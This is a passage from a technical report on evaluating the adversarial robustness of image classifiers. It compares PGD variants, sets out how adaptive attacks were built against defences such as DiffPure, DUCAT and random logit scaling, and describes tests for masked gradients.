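With $u$ for the ordinary PGD step, the update in step 2 is

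$$u^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The second test in step 4 detects loops. A repeated pattern of three small rises followed by one large fall would always pass the 75% rule without making overall progress.

The checkpoints are fractions of the total number of iterations. In a run of 100, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the step size can drop from 16 levels to 0.06. A run of 1,000 keeps the largest step for at least the first 220 iterations. Its loss rises more slowly at first than in a run of 100 but ends higher, so stopping a long run early works less well than planning a short one.

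Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions used three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step of ε/4 most often did best, and the middle column below gives its average.

| Loss | Auto-PGD, average accuracy | Fixed-step PGD, average accuracy | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
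|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.00% | 54.84% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 49.46% | 50.42% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 48.53% | 50.47% | 35 of 43 |

The average gain is between 0.8 and 1.9 points. Fixed steps did better mainly on defences with masked gradients, where the very large step of 2ε worked best. The local gradient is unreliable on such models, and jumping between corners of the allowed perturbation region probably works more like a random search. Auto-PGD loses that advantage when it shrinks its steps.

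*Stop Walking in Circles!* found that Auto-PGD often did no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes did worse. On ImageNet, models' accuracy under fixed-step PGD was usually within 1% of their accuracy under RobustBench's full set of attacks. The models it tested came from RobustBench, while Croce and Hein's collection included many defences that later proved weak. A well-chosen fixed step may be enough for a smooth, adversarially trained model, but an evaluator can't assume that a new defence is such a model.

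### Averaging over random draws

Some defences add noise to the image or transform it at random before classifying it. The gradient then differs each time the evaluator computes it, even for the same image. The standard response is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over $m$ random draws $r_1, \dots, r_m$ of the defence's randomness:

$$g = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(x; r_i),\, y\big)$$

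The noise in this average shrinks only with the square root of $m$. If the noise in one pixel's gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation ten times the size of the gradient's true average, a single draw has the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, 100 draws to 84% and 400 draws to 98%.

Extra iterations can partly replace extra random draws per iteration, because each iteration uses new draws. A pixel that moves the right way in 54% of steps gains a net eight steps per hundred, which is too slow for a 20-step attack but useful over 500 steps.

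Randomness also affects the final measurement, since the same altered image may fool the model on one run and not on the next. If the image fools the model 30% of the time, an average over runs counts the model as 70% robust on that image. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how an evaluation should treat randomness.

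### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses one to clean images before passing them to an ordinary classifier. It adds noise to drown out any adversarial change, then removes the noise.

An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Evaluators have tried several ways around this:

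- They treat the purifier as if it left the image unchanged when they compute the gradient. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
- They use the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient with a numerical solver. DiffPure's developers chose this.
- They compute the gradient through a surrogate, a shorter purification process with fewer denoising steps.
- They use gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. It takes longer but gives the exact gradient.

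Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, compared the results of these methods for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8 levels.

| Gradient and attack settings | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method (the developers' test) | 71.29% |
| Exact gradient, too few steps or draws | 53.52% |
| Surrogate, 200 steps, 20 draws | 51.13% |
| Exact gradient, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |
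| Exact gradient, 200 steps, 40 draws | 45.64% |
| Exact gradient, 400 steps, 20 draws | 46.16% |

Doubling the draws or the steps made no further difference, which suggests that this attack had converged. The test used 512 images, so the standard error is about two points and the last three results are indistinguishable. Earlier tests used weaker settings because the strongest ones require so much computation. With 100 denoising steps, 200 attack steps and 20 draws, the attack runs the diffusion model 400,000 times for each image.

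The surrogate result comes from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), which measured 51.13% with a large classifier and 46.84% with a smaller one. The exact gradient's contribution to their method therefore depends on which classifier is used in the comparison.

In Lee and Kim's experiments on DiffPure, the quality of the gradient and the way the attack handled randomness both had a large effect on measured accuracy. With the smaller classifier and the same averaged PGD attack, replacing the adjoint method with the surrogate lowered accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. When both attacks used the surrogate, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, about 17 points higher than under averaged PGD.

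Weak attacks also hid the harm from one design choice. GDMP, another purification defence, guides the denoising to keep the cleaned image similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two measures of similarity. Under BPDA, all three versions had between 74% and 76% accuracy. Under averaged PGD, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, and 24.06% and 6.88% with it. The guidance probably preserved the adversarial change along with the rest of the image.

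Putting purification in front of an already robust classifier also weakened it. The adversarially trained model's accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%.

A later paper, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), used exact gradients and also found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their developers had claimed. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures against these defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and the amount of randomness.

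Even so, researchers have not settled on one test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites evidence that averaged PGD is more effective than AutoAttack against diffusion defences, but evaluates its own defence using AutoAttack with full gradients so that readers can compare the defence with adversarial training. This comparison is unfair if AutoAttack is much weaker against one of the two.

*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks to a person rather than how much each pixel changes, so this result doesn't replace the figure of about 46%.

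### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It then combines predictions from several layers using CrossMax, a rule that limits the influence of any one layer or class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the developers' code and strengthened the attack in stages, again with a limit of 8 levels.

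| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, on a copy of the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Up to 400 steps and 100 draws, with the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack just by running longer, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the randomness. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the model that averages the layers' predictions, then testing the altered images on the real defence. The last stage lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by another 16 points, but it changed the steps, draws and loss together, so we can't attribute the drop to any one of them.

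Zhang and colleagues also built an attack from Auto-PGD, with 100 draws per step and the same copy of the model. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. Allowing changes of up to 3ε early in the run, then 2ε and finally ε, lowered accuracy to 15.3%, and extending the run to 1,000 steps lowered it to 13.8%. In a separate test on 32 images, the attack needed many draws, but using more than 100 did not consistently improve it. The main results come from only 100 images, so differences of one or two points mean little.

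An error in the first version of this evaluation made the defence look weaker than it was. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Some changes were therefore ten times larger than the limit, and an attack that exceeds the limit can understate robustness, unlike a failed search. One of the defence's developers found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and use a separate script to test them against the original images and the original defence.

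### Tuning attacks and counting their queries

New attacks often seem to beat older ones because their developers allow them more computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A limit on iterations would still have allowed some attacks more computation, since some use several passes per iteration.

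Each attack's score reflects how quickly robust accuracy falls as the permitted change grows. A score of 100% means that, on every image, the attack matched the best result from any of the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the largest change to any pixel, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and ordinary Auto-PGD 97.5%. The basic iterative method, the older attack from which PGD developed, scored 94.6%, and the fast gradient sign method only 62.9%. No attack that ranked first in any category used a fixed step size.

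The software library sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. With a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored about 91% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART makes five random restarts by default instead of one, and the extra restarts used up the fixed budget before the attack could try smaller changes.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while the other uses DLR. The loss probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10.

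AttackBench kept each implementation's default settings, with few exceptions. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) instead tuned an attack to each model. It built 12 versions of the fast minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, using different losses, optimisers and step-size schedules. For each version, a search program tried 32 combinations of settings, predicting from earlier trials which to try next. The search aimed to minimise the median size of a successful change.

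The best settings varied widely. With the DLR loss, gradient descent and a gradually shrinking step, the best initial step was about 8 levels on one CIFAR-10 model and 76 on another. On fresh test images, the tuned attack beat Auto-PGD on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models.

Tuning one version took about 263 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack on 128 images, so tuning all 12 versions takes almost an hour per model. Auto-PGD needed no tuning, so a fair comparison has to count the tuning trials in the other attack's budget. The extra hour is easier to justify for a new defence than for another adversarially trained network, where the default settings usually give nearly the same result as tuning.

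## What makes an attack adaptive, and how is one built?

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how a particular defence reaches its answer. Tuning finds better settings for an attack, but the attack still treats every model as a function from images to logits. Running AutoAttack for ten times as many iterations, for example, makes it stronger but not adaptive, because the evaluator would do the same to any other model. Dividing the logits by 1,000 after discovering that a model's gradients are zero is a small adaptation.

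Developers have learned to test their defences with attacks they call adaptive, but those attacks often don't suit the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They write that the share of defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but they found all thirteen much weaker than their developers had reported. At least three had no adaptive test. For the others, a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen with existing techniques, and concluded that the problem lay in how people carried out the evaluations.

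### The method

Their way of working comes down to five steps:

1. Read the paper and the code, and write down what the defence computes when it classifies an image. The theory behind it and the training procedure often don't matter.
2. Guess why standard attacks fail. Common reasons are unusual logits, a processing step with no gradient, randomness and too few iterations.
3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack comes closer to really fooling the defence.
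4. Attack the whole defence, including any processing before or after the network. If a single part decides the outcome, concentrate on that part.
5. Stay as close as possible to plain gradient ascent. Add a complication only when the simpler version fails, and use the failure to revise the guess in step 2.

A simple attack can break a complicated defence. One of the thirteen defences used three networks and added up four scores for each class, with random sampling throughout. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores differed much between classes. PGD on that score alone, with more random samples than the defence used, brought accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

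Careful evaluators most often go wrong at step 3. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. A simple check is to imagine an optimiser that always finds the permitted change with the highest loss, and ask whether that change would fool the defence. The margin loss passes on an ordinary classifier because its maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. Cross-entropy can fail with three or more classes, as the two altered cat pictures near the start of the report showed.

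A defence called asymmetrical adversarial training had an evaluation that looked sound except for its loss. It trains one detector per class, predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is low. The developers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1. A change that adds 4 to both raises the loss from 1 to 5 and leaves the prediction as it was. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each wrong class $t$ in turn, writing $h_i$ for the score of detector $i$ and maximising

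$$h_t - \max_{i \ne t} h_i$$

until the target was ahead. They then raised $h_t$ further so that the defence would not reject the image. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

The steps are guidance, not rules. Another defence takes a majority vote among three networks that compute at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because fooling any two networks is enough. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't build a better loss.

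### Two of the thirteen in detail

*Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* proposed a defence that changes the training loss. Its network turns an image into a list of features $g(x)$ and assigns the image to the nearest of $K$ fixed points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$. To run standard attacks, the developers used the negative distances to these points as logits and applied a softmax.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest of these logits was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A gap that large makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. The pattern reminded them of defensive distillation, so they divided the logits by a large constant, which had worked against that defense. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 24% to 18%.

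They then dropped the softmax. The defence picks the nearest point, so the attack should move the features towards the point of a wrong class. For each wrong class $i$ in turn, they minimised

$$\|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2^2$$

This reduced accuracy to under 0.5%. An evaluator who had stopped after rescaling the logits would have reported 18% accuracy for a model with almost no robustness. But the final attack both changed the loss and used a separate target for each class. Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise to find out whether PGD with the margin loss would have been enough, so their results don't show how much of the drop was due to the distance loss itself.

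K-winners-take-all is a defense designed to make the gradient useless. In each layer, the network keeps only the $k$ largest values (one in ten in the version Tramèr and colleagues tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values survive, so the output jumps. The defense's developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. They had tested it against attacks of 20 to 40 steps and against adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy.

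Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the model's scores for inputs close to an image. The scores stayed flat over a tiny distance, jumped to a new level and stayed flat again, so the gradient on one plateau gave no information about the next.

The attack needed the general slope across many plateaus. Tramèr and colleagues estimated it at each of 100 steps from 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, or two million copies per image in total. This reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The averaging resembles expectation over transformation, except that this model contains no randomness and the evaluators added the random shifts themselves.

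The network would have been far more robust with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues give a general reason why such combinations reduce robustness. If the attack used during training can't find adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them.

### When part of the defence has no gradient

Many defences clean up the image before classifying it, often with a step that has no useful derivative. Write $p$ for the cleaning step and $f$ for the classifier. The chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

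$$\nabla_x L\big(f(p(x)), y\big) = J_p(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u = p(x)}$$

$J_p$ contains the derivatives of the cleaned pixels with respect to the original ones. If $p$ rounds each pixel value, these derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and so is the whole product.

BPDA, the approximation that evaluators tried on DiffPure, replaces only the factor $J_p$. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced it in 2018. The evaluator finds a smooth function $g$ that behaves roughly like $p$ and uses the derivatives of $g$ instead. The forward pass still uses the real cleaning step, so the loss is the true one. When the cleaned image is close to the original, as it usually is, the simplest choice is $g(x) = x$, which uses the gradient at the cleaned image as the gradient for the original.

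Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, so a pixel with the value 100 becomes 96. Raising it to 101 or 102 has no effect on the classifier, so the true gradient is zero and PGD never changes the pixel. BPDA's gradient estimate indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so the attack keeps increasing the original value. Once that value passes 104, the defence rounds it to 112, so a permitted change of 8 levels, from 100 to 108, changes the value the classifier receives by 16.

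A test can use BPDA and still be inadequate. ME-Net, another of the thirteen, deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers tested it using BPDA with several random restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues reproduced their accuracies under attack of 35% for a normally trained model and 50% for an adversarially trained one. But the restarts didn't account for the randomness within each attack step. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered the accuracies to 15% and 32%, whereas the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, without ME-Net.

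They also checked whether the approximation was reasonable. On CIFAR-10 the reconstruction barely worked, and its output looked much like the image with pixels missing. They therefore tried computing the exact gradient through the deletion and approximating only the reconstruction, but this did slightly worse. The cruder approximation was good enough here, though it had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was.

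Some evaluators wrongly assume that a step in a defence has no gradient. One defence based on the Fourier transform used only differentiable operations, but its developers tested it only by making adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then cleaning them with the defence. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence and classifier together, they fooled the defended model by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model.

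### Defences that act at the moment of classification

The natural baseline for a defence that only adds computation at inference is the same classifier without that computation. Mixup inference, for example, averages the logits over 15 blends, each made of 60% input and 40% another image. Its developers reported roughly 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack when they added it to an adversarially trained model that had 42.5% without it.

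Their attack made several adversarial examples separately and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that averaging examples that each fail is unlikely to produce one that succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the blending inside the attack, so that every gradient included it, and ran 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, almost exactly the model's accuracy without the defence. More steps might have lowered it further, but the blending made each step require more computation.

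Other defences run an optimisation for each input, adjusting the image or the network's weights before classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a range of these in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None was significantly more robust than the fixed model underneath, and some were less robust while also making each prediction slower. An attack on such a defence has to include the optimisation, exactly or through an approximation like BPDA. Adversarial examples made on the fixed model are also worth trying, since they take little computation to make and any that still work show that the defence's optimisation did not help on those images.

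### Dummy classes and the wrong definition of success

The attacks so far have used the correct definition of an error, but the usual definition is wrong for the defence that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They noticed that several kinds of adversarially trained model tend to fail on the same test images, and concluded that it is too strict to require a model to put altered and clean images of a cat in the same class. Their method, DUCAT, gives each of the $K$ classes a dummy twin. In training, the label for a clean image puts most of its weight on the real class and the rest on the twin, while the label for an altered image does the reverse. When the network predicts a twin, the defence converts the answer back to the real class.

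Wang and colleagues reported 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.74% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.92% to 88.81%. They say the conversion makes a real attacker's job harder because it is separate from the network's computation. It shouldn't make the job harder under white-box access, since the attacker knows about the conversion and can reproduce it in one line of code.

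AutoAttack considers an image broken when any other logit exceeds that of the true class $y$:

$$z_y < \max_{i \ne y} z_i$$

The defence gives a wrong answer only when some other class, or its twin, exceeds both members of the true pair:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

Suppose the logits for an altered image of a cat are 2 for cat, 3 for dummy cat, 1 for dog and 0 for dummy dog. By the first test the attack has succeeded and the search can stop, but the defence still answers "cat".

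An evaluator who searches with the first test but scores with the converted answers overestimates robust accuracy, because the attack returns images that the defence handles correctly and each one counts as a success for the defence. If the evaluator also used the first test for scoring, the defence would look weaker than it is.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack around the second test. Its loss lowers both members of the true pair:

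$$L = w\,\mathrm{CE}(z/\Delta,\, y) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(z/\Delta,\, y+K), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, as in MIFPE, so the loss also corrects for scale. The loss gives more weight to whichever member of the pair has the larger logit, and $c$ controls how sharply the weight shifts. On the DUCAT model built on standard adversarial training, $c$ of about 2 worked best. The attack was weaker at $c = 100$, where the weight in effect switches between 0 and 1. That makes sense, because either term alone would push the image towards the other member of the pair.

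The table sets the results beside those of the same training methods without dummy classes, which Wang and colleagues had measured.

| Dataset and training method | AutoAttack, no dummy classes | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
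| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

Adding dummy classes lowered robustness in every row. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robustness fell by at least 17 points, though it had appeared to rise by 12. On that model, DAWA reduced accuracy more in three iterations than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

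The margin loss did particularly badly, leaving 73.03% accuracy on this model, while PGD with cross-entropy left 62.71%. This is probably because the margin loss pushes only towards the runner-up class, which in this defence is often the twin, whereas cross-entropy also gives the other classes some weight.

A simpler adaptive attack follows from step 4. The evaluator could keep the larger logit of each pair, which turns the defence back into an ordinary model with $K$ outputs, and run AutoAttack on that model. Yu and colleagues don't include this attack in their comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from the right definition of success and how much from their particular loss.

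### Random logit scaling

Logit scaling has also been used as a defence against attackers who see only a model's scores. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the logits by a new random factor $m$ at every query. This never changes the predicted class, so the defence does not reduce accuracy.

Score-only attacks compare the results of different queries. Square Attack, for example, tries a random change and keeps it if the gap between the true class and the runner-up narrows. Randomly scaling the logits disrupts this comparison. If a change narrows the gap from 2 to 1.9, but the defence multiplies the logits by 1 for the first query and 5 for the second, the attacker sees the gap grow from 2 to 9.5 and rejects the change. On a CIFAR-10 model, with a limit of 12.75 colour levels and 10,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on every image without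 the defence, on 59.85% with factors between 0.5 and 10, and on 43.05% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000.

The defence hides the size of the logits but leaves their proportions intact. Let $p'_i$ be the probability that the defended model returns for class $i$. The difference between two log-probabilities is the difference between the logits times $m$, and dividing one such difference by another removes the factor:

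$$\frac{\log p'_a - \log p'_b}{\log p'_a - \log p'_c} = \frac{m\,(z_a - z_b)}{m\,(z_a - z_c)} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{z_a - z_c}$$

All three probabilities come from the same query, so they share the same $m$. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the ratio is 2/3 whatever the factor. With the true class as $a$, the runner-up as $b$ and the third class as $c$, this is the ratio inside the DLR loss, which Croce and Hein had published six years earlier. It reaches zero exactly when the runner-up's logit equals the true class's, so an attacker can run Square Attack on it with one query per attempt.

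Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and receives the scaled logits themselves. Under these assumptions, an attack that uses only the ratio and the predicted class gets the same information as it would from the undefended model, apart from rounding, so the defence can't slow it down.

A service that returns probabilities could hide more from the attacker. If the true logit gap is 5, any factor above about 20 makes the runner-up's probability too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the attacker receives a zero. That would happen in roughly 98% of queries with factors up to 1,000, but never with factors up to 10. Returning only a few decimal places would destroy the ratio at smaller factors. In both cases the protection comes from withholding information, which the service could do without a random factor.

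Dashtbani and colleagues tried only one adaptive attack on the defence, and it did not use a ratio. They repeated each query and averaged the answers, as in expectation over transformation. The table gives the success rate of Square Attack with this averaging. The first three rows come from 2,000 images and the last three from 1,000.

| Queries averaged | Factors from 0.5 to 10 | Factors from 0.5 to 1,000 |
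|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% |

Averaging weakens the defence, but it is a very inefficient way to remove a common factor. With factors between 0.5 and 10, the random variation in a single answer is about half the average answer. The attacker would need to average about 5,500 queries before a change and as many after it for a 1% narrowing of the gap to stand out at all from this noise.

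The same paper includes an attack much better fitted to its target, a rival defence from 2022 called AAA-sine. This defence adjusts the returned logits so that the loss repeatedly rises and falls as the attacker makes progress, which traps an attack that only lowers the loss in a trough. The Pendulum attack escapes by reversing direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of iterations, then descends into the next trough. Reversing after ten iterations without progress raised the success rate of Square Attack from 45.80% to 81.42%. The average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946, well within the budget of 10,000.

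In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), one of whom had also worked on random logit scaling, then proposed a defence without randomness, so that attackers would gain nothing by averaging. For every query, their gradient confusion defence (GCD) solves a small optimisation problem to find altered probabilities whose gradient points as far away as possible from the true one, while keeping the predicted class and limiting the total change in the probabilities. With at most 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 30.71% of images against GCD, 43.41% against AAA-sine and 47.31% against random logit scaling.

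For their adaptive test, Javeri and colleagues ran two attacks, averaging and Pendulum, against all three defences on a vision transformer and counted the higher success rate for each defence. GCD had the lowest rate, at 30.12%, compared with 36.19% for random logit scaling and 40.53% for AAA-sine. But neither attack was designed for GCD. Because GCD is deterministic, averaging ten identical answers uses ten queries to learn what one would reveal, and it succeeded on only 24.04% of images. Their ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.83% against GCD on the same type of model, which is higher than either adaptive attack.

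An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is a warning sign. Tramèr and colleagues noticed something similar with mixup inference, where the adaptive and standard attacks gave nearly the same result, and they argue that a properly adapted attack should almost always do substantially better. An attack built for GCD might start with how the defence handles ImageNet. It alters only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling them all to sum to one, so the ratios among the other 980 still follow the true logits. Nobody has shown that these ratios are enough to break the defence, but the published test doesn't rule it out. Both GCD and random logit scaling leave label-only attacks unaffected, though such attacks usually need many more queries.

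### The objection that adaptive attacks depend on skill

If every defence needs its own attack, a robustness figure depends partly on the evaluator's ingenuity and time. The evaluator is often the defence's own developer, who has little incentive to make the attack succeed. Tramèr and colleagues accept that each defence needs its own attack. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they state that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Yu and colleagues, who built DAWA, also complain that each new defence demands manual effort and insight.

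Finding an adversarial example takes skill, but checking one doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or adversarial examples to the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply to the first message. The evaluator's skill therefore matters far more for a claim that a defence is robust than for a claim that it is broken.

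Fixed tests can also overstate a model's robustness. AutoAttack tested DUCAT in the same way as every other model, and the result was about 29 points too high because the test's built-in definition of success was wrong for DUCAT. A developer who knows the test in advance can also end up with a defence that suits it, even without intending to.

Building an adaptive attack depends only partly on inspiration. The attacks on the thirteen defences used familiar tools, and an evaluator can give reasons for stopping. For asymmetrical adversarial training, where accuracy under attack stayed well above zero, Tramèr and colleagues argued that further effort would gain little. The defence and their attack were both simple, the defence had no obvious way of interfering with the gradients, and doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Giving these reasons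 lets readers dispute the decision to stop, which they could not do from an accuracy figure alone.

The objection is strongest when someone wants to compare defences. If experts spent a week attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the figures are not directly comparable, and the more thoroughly tested defence will tend to look worse. Automated searches for adaptive attacks could even out the effort, but they can only choose among the losses and approximations that someone has already given them. A search that used AutoAttack's definition of success would also have missed the flaw in DUCAT.

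## How can an evaluator tell that gradients are masked?

A failed attack looks the same whether the model is robust or the gradient is useless, so evaluators look for results that could not occur if the attack were working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several such results, based on a study of nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine masked their gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. Carlini and colleagues later expanded the list into a set of procedures.

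Many of the tests rely on the fact that an attacker with more information or freedom can always copy a weaker attacker, and so should never do worse.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result that signals trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box comparison | Runs an attack that sees only the model's scores or labels | It breaks images that the gradient-based attack missed |
| Random search | Tries 100,000 or more random changes to each image | Any success where PGD failed |
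| Transfer | Makes adversarial examples on a similar model and tries them on the defence | Lower accuracy than under direct attack |
| One step against many | Compares the fast gradient sign method with PGD | The single step leaves lower accuracy |
| No limit | Lets the attack change pixels without restriction | Accuracy stays above 0% |
| Growing limit | Repeats the attack at larger and larger ε | Accuracy rises, or levels off above random guessing |
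| More iterations | Doubles the length of the search | Accuracy falls further |
| Zero gradients | Counts gradient entries that are exactly zero | A large share of zeros |
| Sweep over α | Attacks at several logit scales and tests on the unchanged model | An α other than 1 leaves clearly lower accuracy |

### Comparing one attack with another

The black-box comparison works best image by image. Suppose PGD breaks 50 of 100 images and a score-only attack breaks 40, including 15 that PGD missed. Those 15 images have adversarial examples that PGD failed to find, but the totals alone would not reveal this because PGD, the better-informed attack, broke more images overall.

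Black-box attacks can also miss adversarial examples. Some estimate a gradient from the model's scores, so a bumpy loss surface can mislead them, as it did with logit squeezing. Rounding the scores also stops these attacks, and Carlini and colleagues say randomised models are the most common reason they fail. A defence is less likely to accidentally obstruct an attack that uses only the predicted label, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image.

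For random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. The search is unlikely to find adversarial examples that fill only a tiny share of the permitted region. If one permitted change in a billion fools the model, 300,000 samples have a 0.03% chance of finding one.

Thermometer encoding failed the transfer test in its developers' own results. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the developers' white-box attack, but adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defence with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

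The gap between 67% and 30% shows that a warning can indicate an overestimate but not its size. A failed transfer attack is even weaker evidence, because adversarial examples often don't transfer between models. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence, and choosing examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence.

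Comparing a single-step attack with a multi-step one can give a misleading diagnosis. PGD was weaker than a single step on the cybersecurity classifiers mentioned earlier because its steps were too small. The comparison correctly indicated a problem with the attack, but the gradients may not have been masked. The test also misses vanished gradients, because neither attack then changes the image and both perform equally.

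### Changing the limit

If there is no limit on how much an attacker can change an image, they can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so every working attack should eventually succeed as the limit is raised. Once the attacker can change each pixel by half the colour range, they can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy should already be down to random guessing.

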